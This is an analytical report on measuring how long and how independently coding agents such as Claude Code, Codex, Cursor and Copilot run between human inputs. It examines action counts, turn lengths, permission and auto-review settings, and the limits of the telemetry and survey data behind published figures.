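# Reported trends in how far coding agents run unattended, 2025 to 2026

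## What coding agents do unattended and how it is recorded

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands on its own until it finishes a task or needs a person. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines at a time for the programmer to accept or reject, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps between one human message and the next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, publish figures on how much work their own products do without human involvement. However, "unattended" can mean several things, and most of the published figures measure only one of them.

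### The agent loop

A coding agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, which carries out what the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact. The harness sends the model the user's prompt, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user. A single prompt can set off hundreds of tool calls.

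A tool call, or action, is one step of that loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might respond with six actions: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.

The user can interrupt the agent while it works. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running action, and the agent waits for new instructions. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which reads it once the current actions finish.

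### Turns and sessions

A turn is the work an agent does from one human input until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses this definition to time turns in Claude Code. Bolin uses the word similarly for Codex, to mean the work from the user's input to the agent's closing message.

Some technical documentation uses "turn" for a much smaller unit. In Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude Code, a turn is one pass through the loop, meaning one reply from the model plus any tool calls it contains. The guide's test-fixing example takes four such turns, three with tool calls and one for the closing message, but would count as a single turn under the definition used for timing.

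Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses another method to divide sessions into turns. Jellyfish sells software that measures the work of engineering teams, and its researchers split each session into minutes. A turn starts with the first minute of agent activity after a minute of user activity, and ends just before the next minute of user activity. Their formula for elapsed time adds one minute, so every turn is recorded as at least one minute long, whereas Anthropic reports turns in seconds.

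A session, or thread in Codex, is the whole exchange between a user and an agent, usually several turns long. Where a session begins and ends depends partly on the user's habits. According to Anthropic, reopening an old Claude Code conversation continues the same session, while branching off a copy creates a new one. Two developers could do identical work but have very different numbers of actions per session if one kept a single session open all week and the other started a new one for every task.

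### Permission prompts and the settings that replace them

Before an action that could do damage, the harness can pause and show a permission prompt, where the user can approve or reject it. In an example from Anthropic, the prompt displays a command that runs a project's tests and offers four options: "Yes", a "Yes" that also covers similar commands in future, a switch to automated review, and "No". After a "Yes", the agent continues within the same turn. A "No" ends the turn unless the user types a reason, in which case the agent receives the reason and keeps working.

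How often these prompts appear depends on the settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users must approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode allows file edits in the project without approval but still requires it for most commands. Users can also save an allow-rule, which lets a named kind of command run without approval. For example, choosing "don't ask again" for a test command saves a rule that applies to every later session in that repository.

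Bypass mode removes nearly all permission prompts, though a few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, still trigger one by default. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

A sandbox, by contrast, limits what a command can reach once it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. In the preset that OpenAI recommends for folders under version control (where a tool such as Git keeps the history of every file), Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A user can also turn approvals off and set the sandbox to read-only, so that Codex never asks and cannot change a file. A low number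 of prompts is therefore weak evidence of how much power an agent has. Prompt counts are also hard to compare between products, since a Codex user on the recommended preset would see fewer prompts than a Claude Code user in Manual mode doing the same job.

In automated review, a second model replaces the person who approves an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project skip this review, while most shell commands and web requests go to a classifier model that allows or blocks each one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns control to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrower system for Codex, in which the reviewing agent checks only actions that would otherwise have paused for a person's approval, typically because they reach outside the sandbox.

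Interactive Claude Code sessions, which a person starts and steers, now start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic notes that auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Since a question ends a turn, this setting could lengthen turns even if users behaved the same way.

### Four meanings of "unattended"

The word can describe at least four conditions:

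- No new instruction: nobody has typed anything since the last prompt.
- No approval: no person has signed off on the individual actions.
- No watching: nobody is following the agent's work as it happens.
- No checking: nobody examines the resulting code before it goes into use.

An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. A developer who switches off every permission prompt approves none of the agent's actions, but still supervises it closely if they follow each step on the screen, ready to press Escape, and then read all the changes line by line. A developer who approves forty commands in a row without reading them and ships the result unread provides little supervision, even though the log records a human decision at every step. People who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

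Anthropic recommends the mode that allows edits without approval to users who would rather review changes afterwards. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes ordinary prompt-by-prompt work, in which the agent returns what it judges to be finished and the user then checks it by hand. Other features are designed for users who may have left. When an agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, the terminal prompt counts down for two minutes and then refuses the deletion, so that the session can continue.

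Usage records cover the four conditions very unevenly. Instructions and approvals leave clear traces. Watching leaves a trace only when the watcher does something, such as interrupting the agent, so a lack of interruptions is weak evidence that nobody was watching. Jellyfish Research tries to measure supervision as the percentage of a turn's time in which a human is actively involved. This measure is useful but appears to rest on keyboard activity, in which case it would count a developer who silently reads along the same as one who is away from the keyboard. Checks on the finished code often happen in a different program, and Anthropic acknowledges that agents its customers build may have human review downstream that it cannot observe.

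### One session, several scores

An invented session shows how the common measures differ. A developer asks an agent where an online shop calculates its discounts, and the agent answers after 4 tool calls and 1 minute. The developer then asks it to fix a rounding error in the discounts, which takes 22 calls and 14 minutes. Finally, the developer asks it to note the fix in the project's documentation, which takes 6 calls and 2 minutes. The agent can edit files without approval, and an allow-rule lets it run the tests, but the developer has to approve two other commands during the repair.

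| Measure | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chain | 22 actions | Most tool calls after any one prompt |
| Actions per prompt | 10.7 | 32 calls divided by 3 prompts |
| Calls per session | 32 | 4 + 22 + 6 |
| Longest turn | 14 minutes | Duration of the repair |
| Full auto-approval | No | Two actions needed a person's approval |

All five results are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline. The longest chain is twice the average per prompt because it covers only the one big job, while the average includes the two small ones. The approval measure is all-or-nothing, so this session, in which 30 of the 32 actions ran without the developer's approval, falls into the same category as one in which the developer approved every action. None of the five results shows whether the developer watched the repair or read the new code.

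The results also depend on whether clicking "approve" breaks a chain, which published sources rarely specify. Suppose the two approvals came just before the tenth and sixteenth actions of the repair. If an approval counts as human input, the chain of 22 splits into chains of 9, 6 and 7, and the session's longest chain drops to 9. Actions per human input fall from 10.7 to 6.4 because there are five inputs instead of three.

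The same difficulty applies to measuring time. If the developer was away for five of the 14 minutes while a permission prompt was on the screen, the agent worked for only nine. Anthropic lists three ways a turn can end, and approvals are not among them. This suggests that the clock keeps running while a prompt is waiting, though the definition leaves this unclear.

### Where the figures come from

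Most of the evidence is telemetry, the usage records that software sends automatically to its maker or to the user's employer. Makers' telemetry is large in scale. Anthropic, for example, studied about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Telemetry is most complete for a maker's own product. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but when customers build their own agents on its models, it sees separate tool calls that it cannot reliably join into sessions. It therefore cannot measure chain lengths or turn lengths for those agents.

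Employers can collect the same kind of telemetry from their own developers. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* lists an identifier that ties each action to the prompt that triggered it, a field for whether a person or a saved setting approved the action, and a separate measure of time spent waiting for permission. Codex can log approvals similarly, but OpenAI leaves this export off by default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company uses such logs to track adoption among its own staff. Jellyfish Research combined Claude Code telemetry with GitHub activity. It could not distinguish users who interrupted the agent from those who added information, and it did not determine from the records how each session had started.

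Either kind of telemetry can record software activity as human activity. Anthropic states that Claude Code logs a prompt event even for turns it starts on its own. In Anthropic's programming interface, the result of every tool call comes back as a "user" message, so a careless count would treat each one as a message from a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) that when people use Claude Code to launch further sessions, messages written by the model may look just like typed ones. A spot check of 100 messages from its most advanced user found no obvious errors, so the problem was probably small in that sample. Such errors make agents look more closely attended than they are, because each machine-written message looks like a person returning to the session.

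Surveys can cover whether developers watch an agent work and check its code, which telemetry mostly misses, but they depend on developers remembering and describing their habits accurately. Some studies combine methods. For example, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and examined internal usage data.

Telemetry studies often report percentiles because a few very long turns can distort an average. The median is the middle value when turns are sorted by length. In the invented session, the turns last 1, 2 and 14 minutes, so the median is 2 minutes while the average is 5.7. The 99.9th percentile is the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, or 100 turns out of 100,000. The median describes ordinary use and the 99.9th percentile describes extreme use, and either can change without the other. If the longest 0.5% of turns doubled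 in length and the rest stayed the same, the 99.9th percentile would double and the median would not change.

These are percentiles of turns, not of people. The published value at the 99.9th percentile would be the same whether most developers had such a turn once every thousand prompts or a small group had one every day.

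## How many actions agents take between human inputs

The clearest comparison of action counts over time covers Anthropic's own staff. In December 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. The longest run of consecutive tool calls in each transcript averaged 9.8 in February and 21.2 in August, an increase of 116%. Over the same six months, the average number of user messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

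For the wider public, Claude Code takes about ten actions per prompt and Cursor takes about 145 per session. The figures differ mostly because the companies count different things.

### Longer chains among Anthropic's staff

Anthropic says Claude Code used to complete about 10 actions before needing human input and now "generally handles around 20". But Anthropic counted only the longest chain of actions in each transcript, which can be twice the average per prompt, as in the invented session earlier. In August 2025, Claude Code therefore probably took well under 20 actions, typically, between messages from an Anthropic employee.

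The longest chain doubled even though sessions had fewer human turns, which makes the result more convincing in one respect. A session with four prompts has fewer chances to produce a long chain than a session with six, so its longest chain would on average be shorter if chain lengths had not changed. But employees may also have learned to put into one message what they used to spread over two or three. Two chains of ten actions would then become one chain of twenty, with the agent doing no more work than before. The total number of tool calls per transcript would help to separate these possibilities, because merging prompts leaves the total unchanged, but Anthropic published only the longest chain and the number of turns.

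The company does not specify whether approvals count as human input. If they do, employees who saved more allow-rules between February and August would have had longer chains of actions between inputs, even if they typed nothing different.

Employees also gave the agent harder work. Anthropic rated the complexity of each transcript from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for work that would take a human expert weeks or months. The average rose from 3.2 in February to 3.8 in August. Its example of a task near the February average is troubleshooting Python import errors, and its example for August is building and tuning a caching system. The share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%.

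A shift towards feature work would raise the average chain length even if no kind of task took more actions than before. As a rough calculation, if the longest chain averaged 25 actions in transcripts with feature work and 8 in all others in both months, the change in mix would raise the overall average from 10.4 to 14.3, about a third of the reported rise. For the change in mix to produce the whole rise, the longest chains would have to average 53 actions in feature work and fewer than 3 everywhere else, which is hard to believe. Chains therefore probably lengthened within kinds of work too, but the tasks within each kind may also have become harder, which this calculation cannot show.

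### Two points and a doubling time

It is easy to turn the staff figures into a growth rate. If growth was exponential, the doubling time is the six months between the samples divided by the number of doublings:

6 ÷ log₂(21.2 ÷ 9.8) = 6 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 5.4 months

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption. Many curves pass through any two points, and they soon diverge. The table extends three that fit Anthropic's two averages exactly.

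| Assumed path | May 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 14.4 | 45.9 | 99.2 |
| Straight line | 15.5 | 32.6 | 44.0 |
| One jump, then level | 9.8 or 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

Even a third sample, halfway between the other two, would hardly have distinguished exponential from linear growth, because the two paths differ by about one action in May 2025. Anthropic's confidence intervals do not help either, because they show only how precise each average is, not how the average changed between samples.

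In February 2026 Anthropic reported that human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Its earlier study had reported a fall in human turns per transcript, from 6.2 to 4.1 by August 2025. Each study supports a fall within its own period, but the two falls cannot be combined because the August figures are inconsistent. Interventions, in the usual sense of the word, should be rarer than human turns, which include the opening request, yet the August figure for interventions is higher. The company must have counted different things or sampled different sessions.

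The later study, unlike the earlier one, includes a measure of results. People could intervene less because the agent needs less help or because they have stopped paying attention, and inattention should lead to worse work. According to Anthropic, the success rate on the most challenging internal tasks doubled over the same four months. This is evidence against inattention, but it is not conclusive, partly because Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each had succeeded. The success rate also covers only the hardest level, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions, so the two changes may have happened in different tasks.

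### Ten actions per prompt in public use

Anthropic's employees build the product they use, so they are a poor guide to how other people use it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much wider group of users, drawing on the roughly 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 mentioned earlier. A typical session had about four turns. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output.

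Anthropic reports that the agent averaged more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions, more than 200 in one session in 270, and more than 500 in one in 2,300. If the overall average of ten actions per prompt weights every session equally, the top 2% of sessions contribute at least two of those ten actions.

Anthropic left out "headless" runs, in which a single command starts the agent with one prompt, and sessions run through other companies' code editors or software built with its development kit. Much of this use is automated, so the figure of ten actions per prompt describes conversations and omits much of the work agents do unattended. The main report also pools all seven months into one average, so it cannot show whether the number was rising.

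Anthropic found large differences between users. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-step scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and who tended to correct whom. Job titles did not matter, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language would rate as a beginner. In novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with twelve actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

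Much of this gap seems to come from the work that experts bring. When the company compared users while holding constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with a 140% difference between the raw figures of five and twelve. The smaller gap is still statistically significant, but its cause is uncertain. A precise request can keep an agent usefully busy for longer, but Claude also inferred expertise partly from precision, so the association may partly reflect how expertise was rated.

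The same study also compared sessions by who made the decisions, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of autonomy. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic counted about eight actions per turn in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

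Action counts are therefore somewhat related to who makes the decisions. Part of the link may be mechanical, since an agent that takes sixteen actions without user input makes more choices along the way, and the classifier attributes those choices to Claude. The difference is also modest compared with the variation between sessions. Sessions in which users leave the planning to Claude have twice as many actions, whereas the busiest sessions have ten or fifty times the average.

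### Why 21, 10 and 145 do not form a series

Cursor counts tool calls over whole sessions. Its *Developer Habits Report: Spring 2026* put the mean at 113.6 on 1 March 2026 and 145.1 on 16 May, a rise of 28% in eleven weeks. In November 2026 the company's Insights page still featured the report but no longer showed these figures.

The three best-known numbers are 21 actions in August 2025, 10 over the following winter and 145 in May 2026. They measure different things, so the apparent drop and fourteenfold rise did not take place. The 21 is the average longest chain of actions among Anthropic's staff. The 10 is an average over prompts from Claude Code's wider public, including the many small ones. The 145 counts everything an agent did in a session of a different product, however often the user stepped in.

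The total number of actions in a session is a poor measure of how many an agent takes between human inputs. A session of about 145 actions could consist of three prompts with 48 actions each or 29 prompts with five each. Cursor's average would rise if its agents did more on each prompt or if developers kept the same session open for longer. A small group of heavy users may also raise the average. Cursor reports that the most engaged 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the units of text that models process, in a recent four-week period.

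Three other datasets allow a comparison of the two kinds of count within one population. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released logs of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and Codex. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to log them publicly. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed one week of telemetry from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, covering 13.5 million sessions in June 2026. The table gives averages. The per-prompt figures for SWE-chat and Copilot were calculated by dividing the published totals or averages.

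| Sessions | Prompts per session | Tool calls per prompt | Tool calls per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, public (Anthropic) | about 4 | about 10 | – |
| Claude Code and Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | 9.2 | 10.8 | 101.4 |
| Several agents (Baumann and colleagues) | about 13 | about 9 | about 111 |
| GitHub Copilot (Liu and colleagues) | 6.1 | about 7 | 43.6 |
| Cursor, 16 May 2026 (Cursor) | – | – | 145.1 |

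Agents make about 7 to 11 tool calls per prompt in all four datasets that allow the comparison, even though the products and users differ a great deal. Session totals vary much more, largely because people send different numbers of prompts per session. If Cursor's agents also made about ten calls per prompt, its total of 145 would take 14 or 15 prompts. That rate is a guess, but the highest total in the table need not come from the most independent agents.

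Few prompts are close to these averages. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median prompt led to only 2 tool calls, and at least a quarter of prompts led to none. One prompt in ten led to 30 or more, and one in a hundred led to 113 or more. The Copilot data are similarly skewed, with a median of 13 tool calls per session and an average of 43.6.

Some stretches that look unattended contain human input. Claude Code gives the agent a tool for asking the user a question, and Baumann and colleagues count each use as one more call within the turn. They recorded 8,601 such calls, about one for every 27 prompts. Zhu and colleagues point out that corrections typed while the agent works arrive together with a tool result. A program that looks only for new prompts would therefore miss them and record an unbroken chain of actions.

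### Harder tasks, smaller steps and repeated failures

A rising count could mean that developers leave more to the agent. It could also mean that the tasks are bigger, that the software splits the same work into smaller actions, or that the agent keeps failing and retrying.

The number of actions an agent takes between human inputs depends on the size and kind of task. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot users by what they mostly do. The largest group, 42% of users, mainly explores files and looks things up, and their agents made 4.8 tool calls per turn. Another 9% give the agent complex, multi-step jobs, and their agents made 20. A developer who moves from asking about code to requesting features would therefore raise the average even if they watched the agent just as closely. Handing over a bigger task is still a kind of delegation, but it is a change in what people ask for, and the count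 alone cannot show whether they have changed how they supervise the agent.

How much work one action does depends on the harness. The totals that Zhu and colleagues report work out to about 53 tool calls per session in Claude Code and 183 in Codex, in a small group where some people used both. The sessions may have involved different work, but the tools also differ. The three most common in Claude Code run a shell command, read a file and edit a file. The three most common in Codex run a command, send input to a command that is already running, and apply a set of edits, so working with one long-running program can add several calls to a Codex total. Codex also made about 1.3 tool calls for each reply from the model, compared with 1.0 in Claude Code. Splitting one tool into two, or merging two into one, changes the action count without changing what the agent achieves.

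Subagents, helper agents to which the main agent passes part of a job, complicate the count further. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent used at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Launching a subagent is a single tool call, but the subagent may then make dozens of its own, and companies could reasonably differ on whether to include those in the total.

Failures may explain some of the long runs of actions between human inputs. In the Copilot data, tool failures occurred in 9% of turns, and Liu and colleagues found that those turns had a median of 36 calls to the model, four times the normal number. Commands and builds succeeded only about 73% of the time. An agent can run a build, read the error, change a line and try again many times before anyone steps in, so a long autonomous chain may produce nothing useful.

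The fourfold difference overstates the effect of failures, however, because longer turns have more calls that can fail. If every call had a 2% chance of failing and failures never led to extra calls, about 10% of 5-call turns and 55% of 40-call turns would include a failure. Turns with failures would still be much longer on average. Some of the extra calls are surely retries, since agents usually try again after an error, but the Copilot figures do not show how many.

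Better models can raise or lower the count. A more capable agent may persist with a job that an earlier one would have abandoned or handed back, which raises the count. It may also find the faulty line sooner and finish in 6 calls what used to take 20, which lowers the count even though the developer has delegated just as much work. Comparing the same tasks across successive models would separate these effects from changes in what people ask for. The staff study does not allow this comparison because its tasks grew harder between February and August.

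## How long agents run between human inputs

The best-known evidence that coding agents are running longer without human input comes from Anthropic's February 2026 report on agent autonomy. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

### The rise and the dip

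Anthropic plotted the 99.9th percentile of run time between human inputs as a seven-day rolling average across all interactive Claude Code use. The average rose steadily until early January and fell somewhat from mid-January. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic puts the 99.9th percentile at about 42 minutes.

Anthropic offers two possible reasons for the decline. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which could have changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the second explanation is right, the holidays had probably lengthened the longest turns, and part of the rise to the January peak was seasonal.

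Outside accounts differ on how the chart ends. The technology news site The Decoder reports a slight decline from mid-January. *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, an issue of the Latent Space newsletter, describes a dip and then a rebound when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic does not mention a rebound in its own text. The chart stops in February, so any rebound covers a few weeks at most.

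Anthropic's next large study of Claude Code, in June 2026, covered sessions up to April but did not extend the run-length series. Anthropic instead counted actions per prompt and referred readers to the February report for run length.

### What a longer tail can show

The rise is evidence that the longest Claude Code turns got longer for about three months, not that typical use changed. Anthropic found that nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly where it was, so almost all the growth was in the longest 1% of turns.

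Fewer than one turn in a thousand lasted 25 minutes in late September, but more than one in a thousand lasted 45 minutes in early January. Even within that 1%, the percentile doesn't show whether the same few people left the agent alone for longer or more people began to do so.

Some users' habits may also have changed even though the median stayed flat. Anthropic points out that a fast-growing product keeps adding beginners, who give the agent less freedom, and their short turns could hide longer ones among established users.

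Rare long turns can take up a good deal of an agent's time. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers, the average turn lasted 4.3 minutes and one in a hundred lasted 43.9 minutes or more. The longest 1% of turns therefore made up at least a tenth of the time the agents spent responding. These turns are a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary prompt, but they matter more for estimating how many hours agents spend working alone.

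### Other measurements of turn length

Three other datasets include turn lengths. They agree that most turns are over within about a minute, and differ widely on the longest ones.

| Source | Sessions | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, September 2025 to February 2026 | 40–55 sec | – | – | under 25 to over 45 min |
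| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, January to September 2026 | about 20 sec | under 90 sec | – | 55 min |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 sec | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | – |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code, spring 2026 | 1 min | – | 27 min | 94 min |

Anthropic's telemetry is the only evidence for the doubling it reported, because none of the other datasets can confirm it. Baumann and colleagues have data only from January 2026, when the rise was ending. Zhu and colleagues cover the months of the rise but pool them into one distribution, and the Jellyfish data start later.

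Baumann and colleagues restricted their analysis to Claude Code so they could compare it with Anthropic's. Their chart over time shows a fairly stable median and a fluctuating tail, which gives little support to their statement that agents work autonomously for longer. Some of the fluctuation is probably chance. If Claude Code accounted for the same share of prompts as it did of sessions, about 69%, the dataset holds roughly 158,000 Claude Code turns. Only about 158 of those, or four or five a week, lie above the 99.9th percentile, so a few unusual jobs could move that percentile in any given week.

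The 55-minute figure is also weak evidence of an increase from Anthropic's 45 minutes. It pools eight months of sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of all sessions in the dataset come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

Zhu and colleagues recorded much longer turns, seemingly in large part because of who took part. They logged their own daily research work, which includes building and evaluating computer systems. About one in a hundred of their turns lasted roughly 45 minutes or more, compared with closer to one in a thousand among Claude Code users in general. A larger pool of logs on the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, has somewhat shorter turns, with a median of 26 seconds and a 99th percentile of 37.1 minutes, but the difference could easily be due to different contributors.

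Turn length also varies by task. Baumann and colleagues found that prompts to write or change code led to turns averaging 6.3 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for prompts about understanding or testing code. Both averages are well above the 90th percentile for Claude Code in the same dataset. Either a few very long turns must be raising the averages, or the other agents in the dataset must run for much longer.

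### Turn lengths in Jellyfish's data

Jellyfish Research reports a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes in its customers' Claude Code telemetry, the highest of the three sources that give one. The median was 1 minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes and the 99th percentile 27 minutes. Jellyfish labels this distribution "session duration", but its separate chart of turns has similar values at the high end, so the figures probably describe turns.

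Jellyfish's 94 minutes and Anthropic's 45 are not directly comparable, so the difference is not evidence that the longest turns doubled again by the spring. Jellyfish's data come from companies that buy its engineering analytics, while Anthropic's come from Claude Code's users at large. Anthropic's series also covers only interactive sessions, whereas Jellyfish did not separate sessions started by people from those started by scripts. A scripted session may have no human input, in which case its one turn lasts until the session closes.

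Timing by the minute distorts the results further. One minute is the lowest value Jellyfish's formula can produce, so its median could reflect a typical turn of 20 seconds or 50. Read literally, the definition also excludes work that starts and finishes within the same minute as the user's typing. If half of all turns were excluded this way, the 99.9th percentile of the remaining turns would be the 99.95th percentile of all turns, and the tail would look longer than it is.

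Jellyfish Research's main claim about change over time is that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 "pushed the boundaries" of how long agents can run. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of run length stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it started lower in mid-March, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April.

The chart supports this only for the spike. By late April the level was near 90 minutes, which is within the older model's range, so the lasting gain was small or nil. The spike may come from very few turns. On a day with 2,000 Opus 4.7 turns, for example, the two or three longest would determine the 99.9th percentile. Jellyfish explains the pattern as users exploring a new model and gradually learning how far to trust it. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the first people to switch had the biggest jobs.

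### Working time and waiting time

All of these figures measure elapsed time, including time when the agent is doing nothing. Jellyfish's "wall minutes" include idle gaps. In a small sample of the longest runs, its researchers found one agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Another was repeating a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing any output, which Jellyfish Research describes as closer to a bot than an agent. Jellyfish also defines a count of active minutes, but its published percentiles use wall minutes.

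Zhu and colleagues measured tool time at 59.8% of total time across all turns and the model's own output at 41.0%, with a slight overlap because the two can run at once. The median turn had 28.8 seconds of model output and only 0.3 seconds of tool time, while at the 99th percentile, tool time was 34.4 minutes and model output was 13.6 minutes. Most tool calls finish almost instantly. Calls of over a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. SyFI TraceLab gives almost the same proportions for the project's larger pool, 3.4% and 83.6%.

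An agent's total run time can be much longer than the time its model spends working. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed Claude Code agents overnight as they built 11 features for an iPhone app, one after another, over 14.6 hours. The model was working for 26% of that time, or about 3.8 hours. The rest was builds, tests, simulator checks, other tool calls and idle time between turns. An AI agent sorted the time into these categories and estimated that it had misclassified about 10% of it. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but sorting errors are too small to explain the gap between 3.8 and 14.6 hours. One developer's app is also weak evidence about other developers' apps.

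Time an agent spends waiting, such as for a 40-minute test suite to finish, is still unattended time. But elapsed time doesn't measure how much the agent did or decided while the developer was away. If a company replaced a slow test suite with a fast one, its longest turns would get shorter even if its developers delegated exactly the same jobs.

Faster models have the same effect. Anthropic acknowledges this, and notes that its Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. If model output takes up 41% of a turn, as in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, that increase would shorten the turn by about a quarter:

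0.41 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 0.25

The user's instructions and the agent's work would be identical. Subagents can also shorten turns by running several parts of a job at once. The median turn length could therefore stay flat even as agents gradually do more work per turn, while the longest turns may be getting longer partly because of slow commands and stuck agents. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 human interruptions, and in 17% of them Claude had been slow, hanging or excessive.

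The measured length of a turn can include time spent waiting for the user. Zhu and colleagues report that Claude Code's tool for asking the user a question can take minutes to return, and they count that wait as tool time within the turn. Anthropic instead treats the turn as over when the agent asks a question. Permission prompts may also add waiting time. For 253,391 Codex tool calls, Zhu and colleagues compared the total time from request to result with the running time the tool reported. Of the 418.1 hours in total, 77.8 hours (18.6%) fell outside the reported running time. The median gap was 0.13 seconds, but 1% of calls had a gap of 10 seconds or more, and the researchers suspect that many of the long gaps came from shell commands waiting for approval.

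If elapsed time includes waiting for permission, the longest turns could get shorter as developers give agents more control. For example, if a developer goes to lunch and misses a permission prompt for 40 minutes, the log shows a turn of more than 40 minutes, even though the agent was blocked for nearly all of it. If the developer then turns on auto-approval, such turns disappear.

Long turns produce more finished work per turn than short ones. Jellyfish Research linked turns to GitHub activity and found an average of 0.020 commits (saved sets of code changes) for turns below the 90th percentile of length and 0.404 for those above the 99.9th. Jellyfish takes this twentyfold difference as a sign that long-running agents are more productive. However, the longest turns last at least 94 minutes each, so they yield at best one commit per 233 minutes. If the short turns average two minutes, a guess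 consistent with the published percentiles, they yield one per 100 minutes. The longest turns may therefore produce less per minute of elapsed time, as one would expect if they include a lot of waiting.

### Supervision in short and long turns

Jellyfish also tried to measure how closely people supervise long runs. It classified supervision as low when the human accounted for 30% or less of a turn's time, medium at 30–50%, and high above 50%. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length and 83% of those above the 99.9th. This looks like strong evidence that people leave agents alone on the biggest jobs.

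Much of the contrast follows from dividing by the length of the turn. Suppose a person is active for exactly one minute in every turn, however long it lasts:

| Length of turn | Human share of the time | Supervision band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | High |
| 2 minutes | 50% | Medium |
| 4 minutes | 25% | Low |
| 27 minutes | 3.7% | Low |
| 94 minutes | 1.1% | Low |

The person behaves identically in all five rows. Under this assumption, a turn falls into the low band once it lasts 3 minutes 20 seconds. Jellyfish's ordinary turns have a median of one minute, and only one in twenty exceeds eight minutes, so few reach that length and a figure near 9% would be unsurprising. The longest turns would all be in the low band.

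In 17% of the very long turns, a human was apparently active for more than 30% of the time, which in a 94-minute turn means over 28 minutes. If the measurement is right, some very long turns receive an unexpected amount of attention.

The reported percentage may be wrong. Jellyfish defines a turn as ending just before the next minute of user activity, so a turn should contain no user activity, yet the percentage implies half an hour of it. Jellyfish Research says that it condensed turns into sessions to analyse supervision, and at one point calls the measure "user share", so the percentage may describe the user's share of the whole session. In that case, a developer who typed for an hour and then left the agent alone for 94 minutes could appear to have supervised the long run closely.

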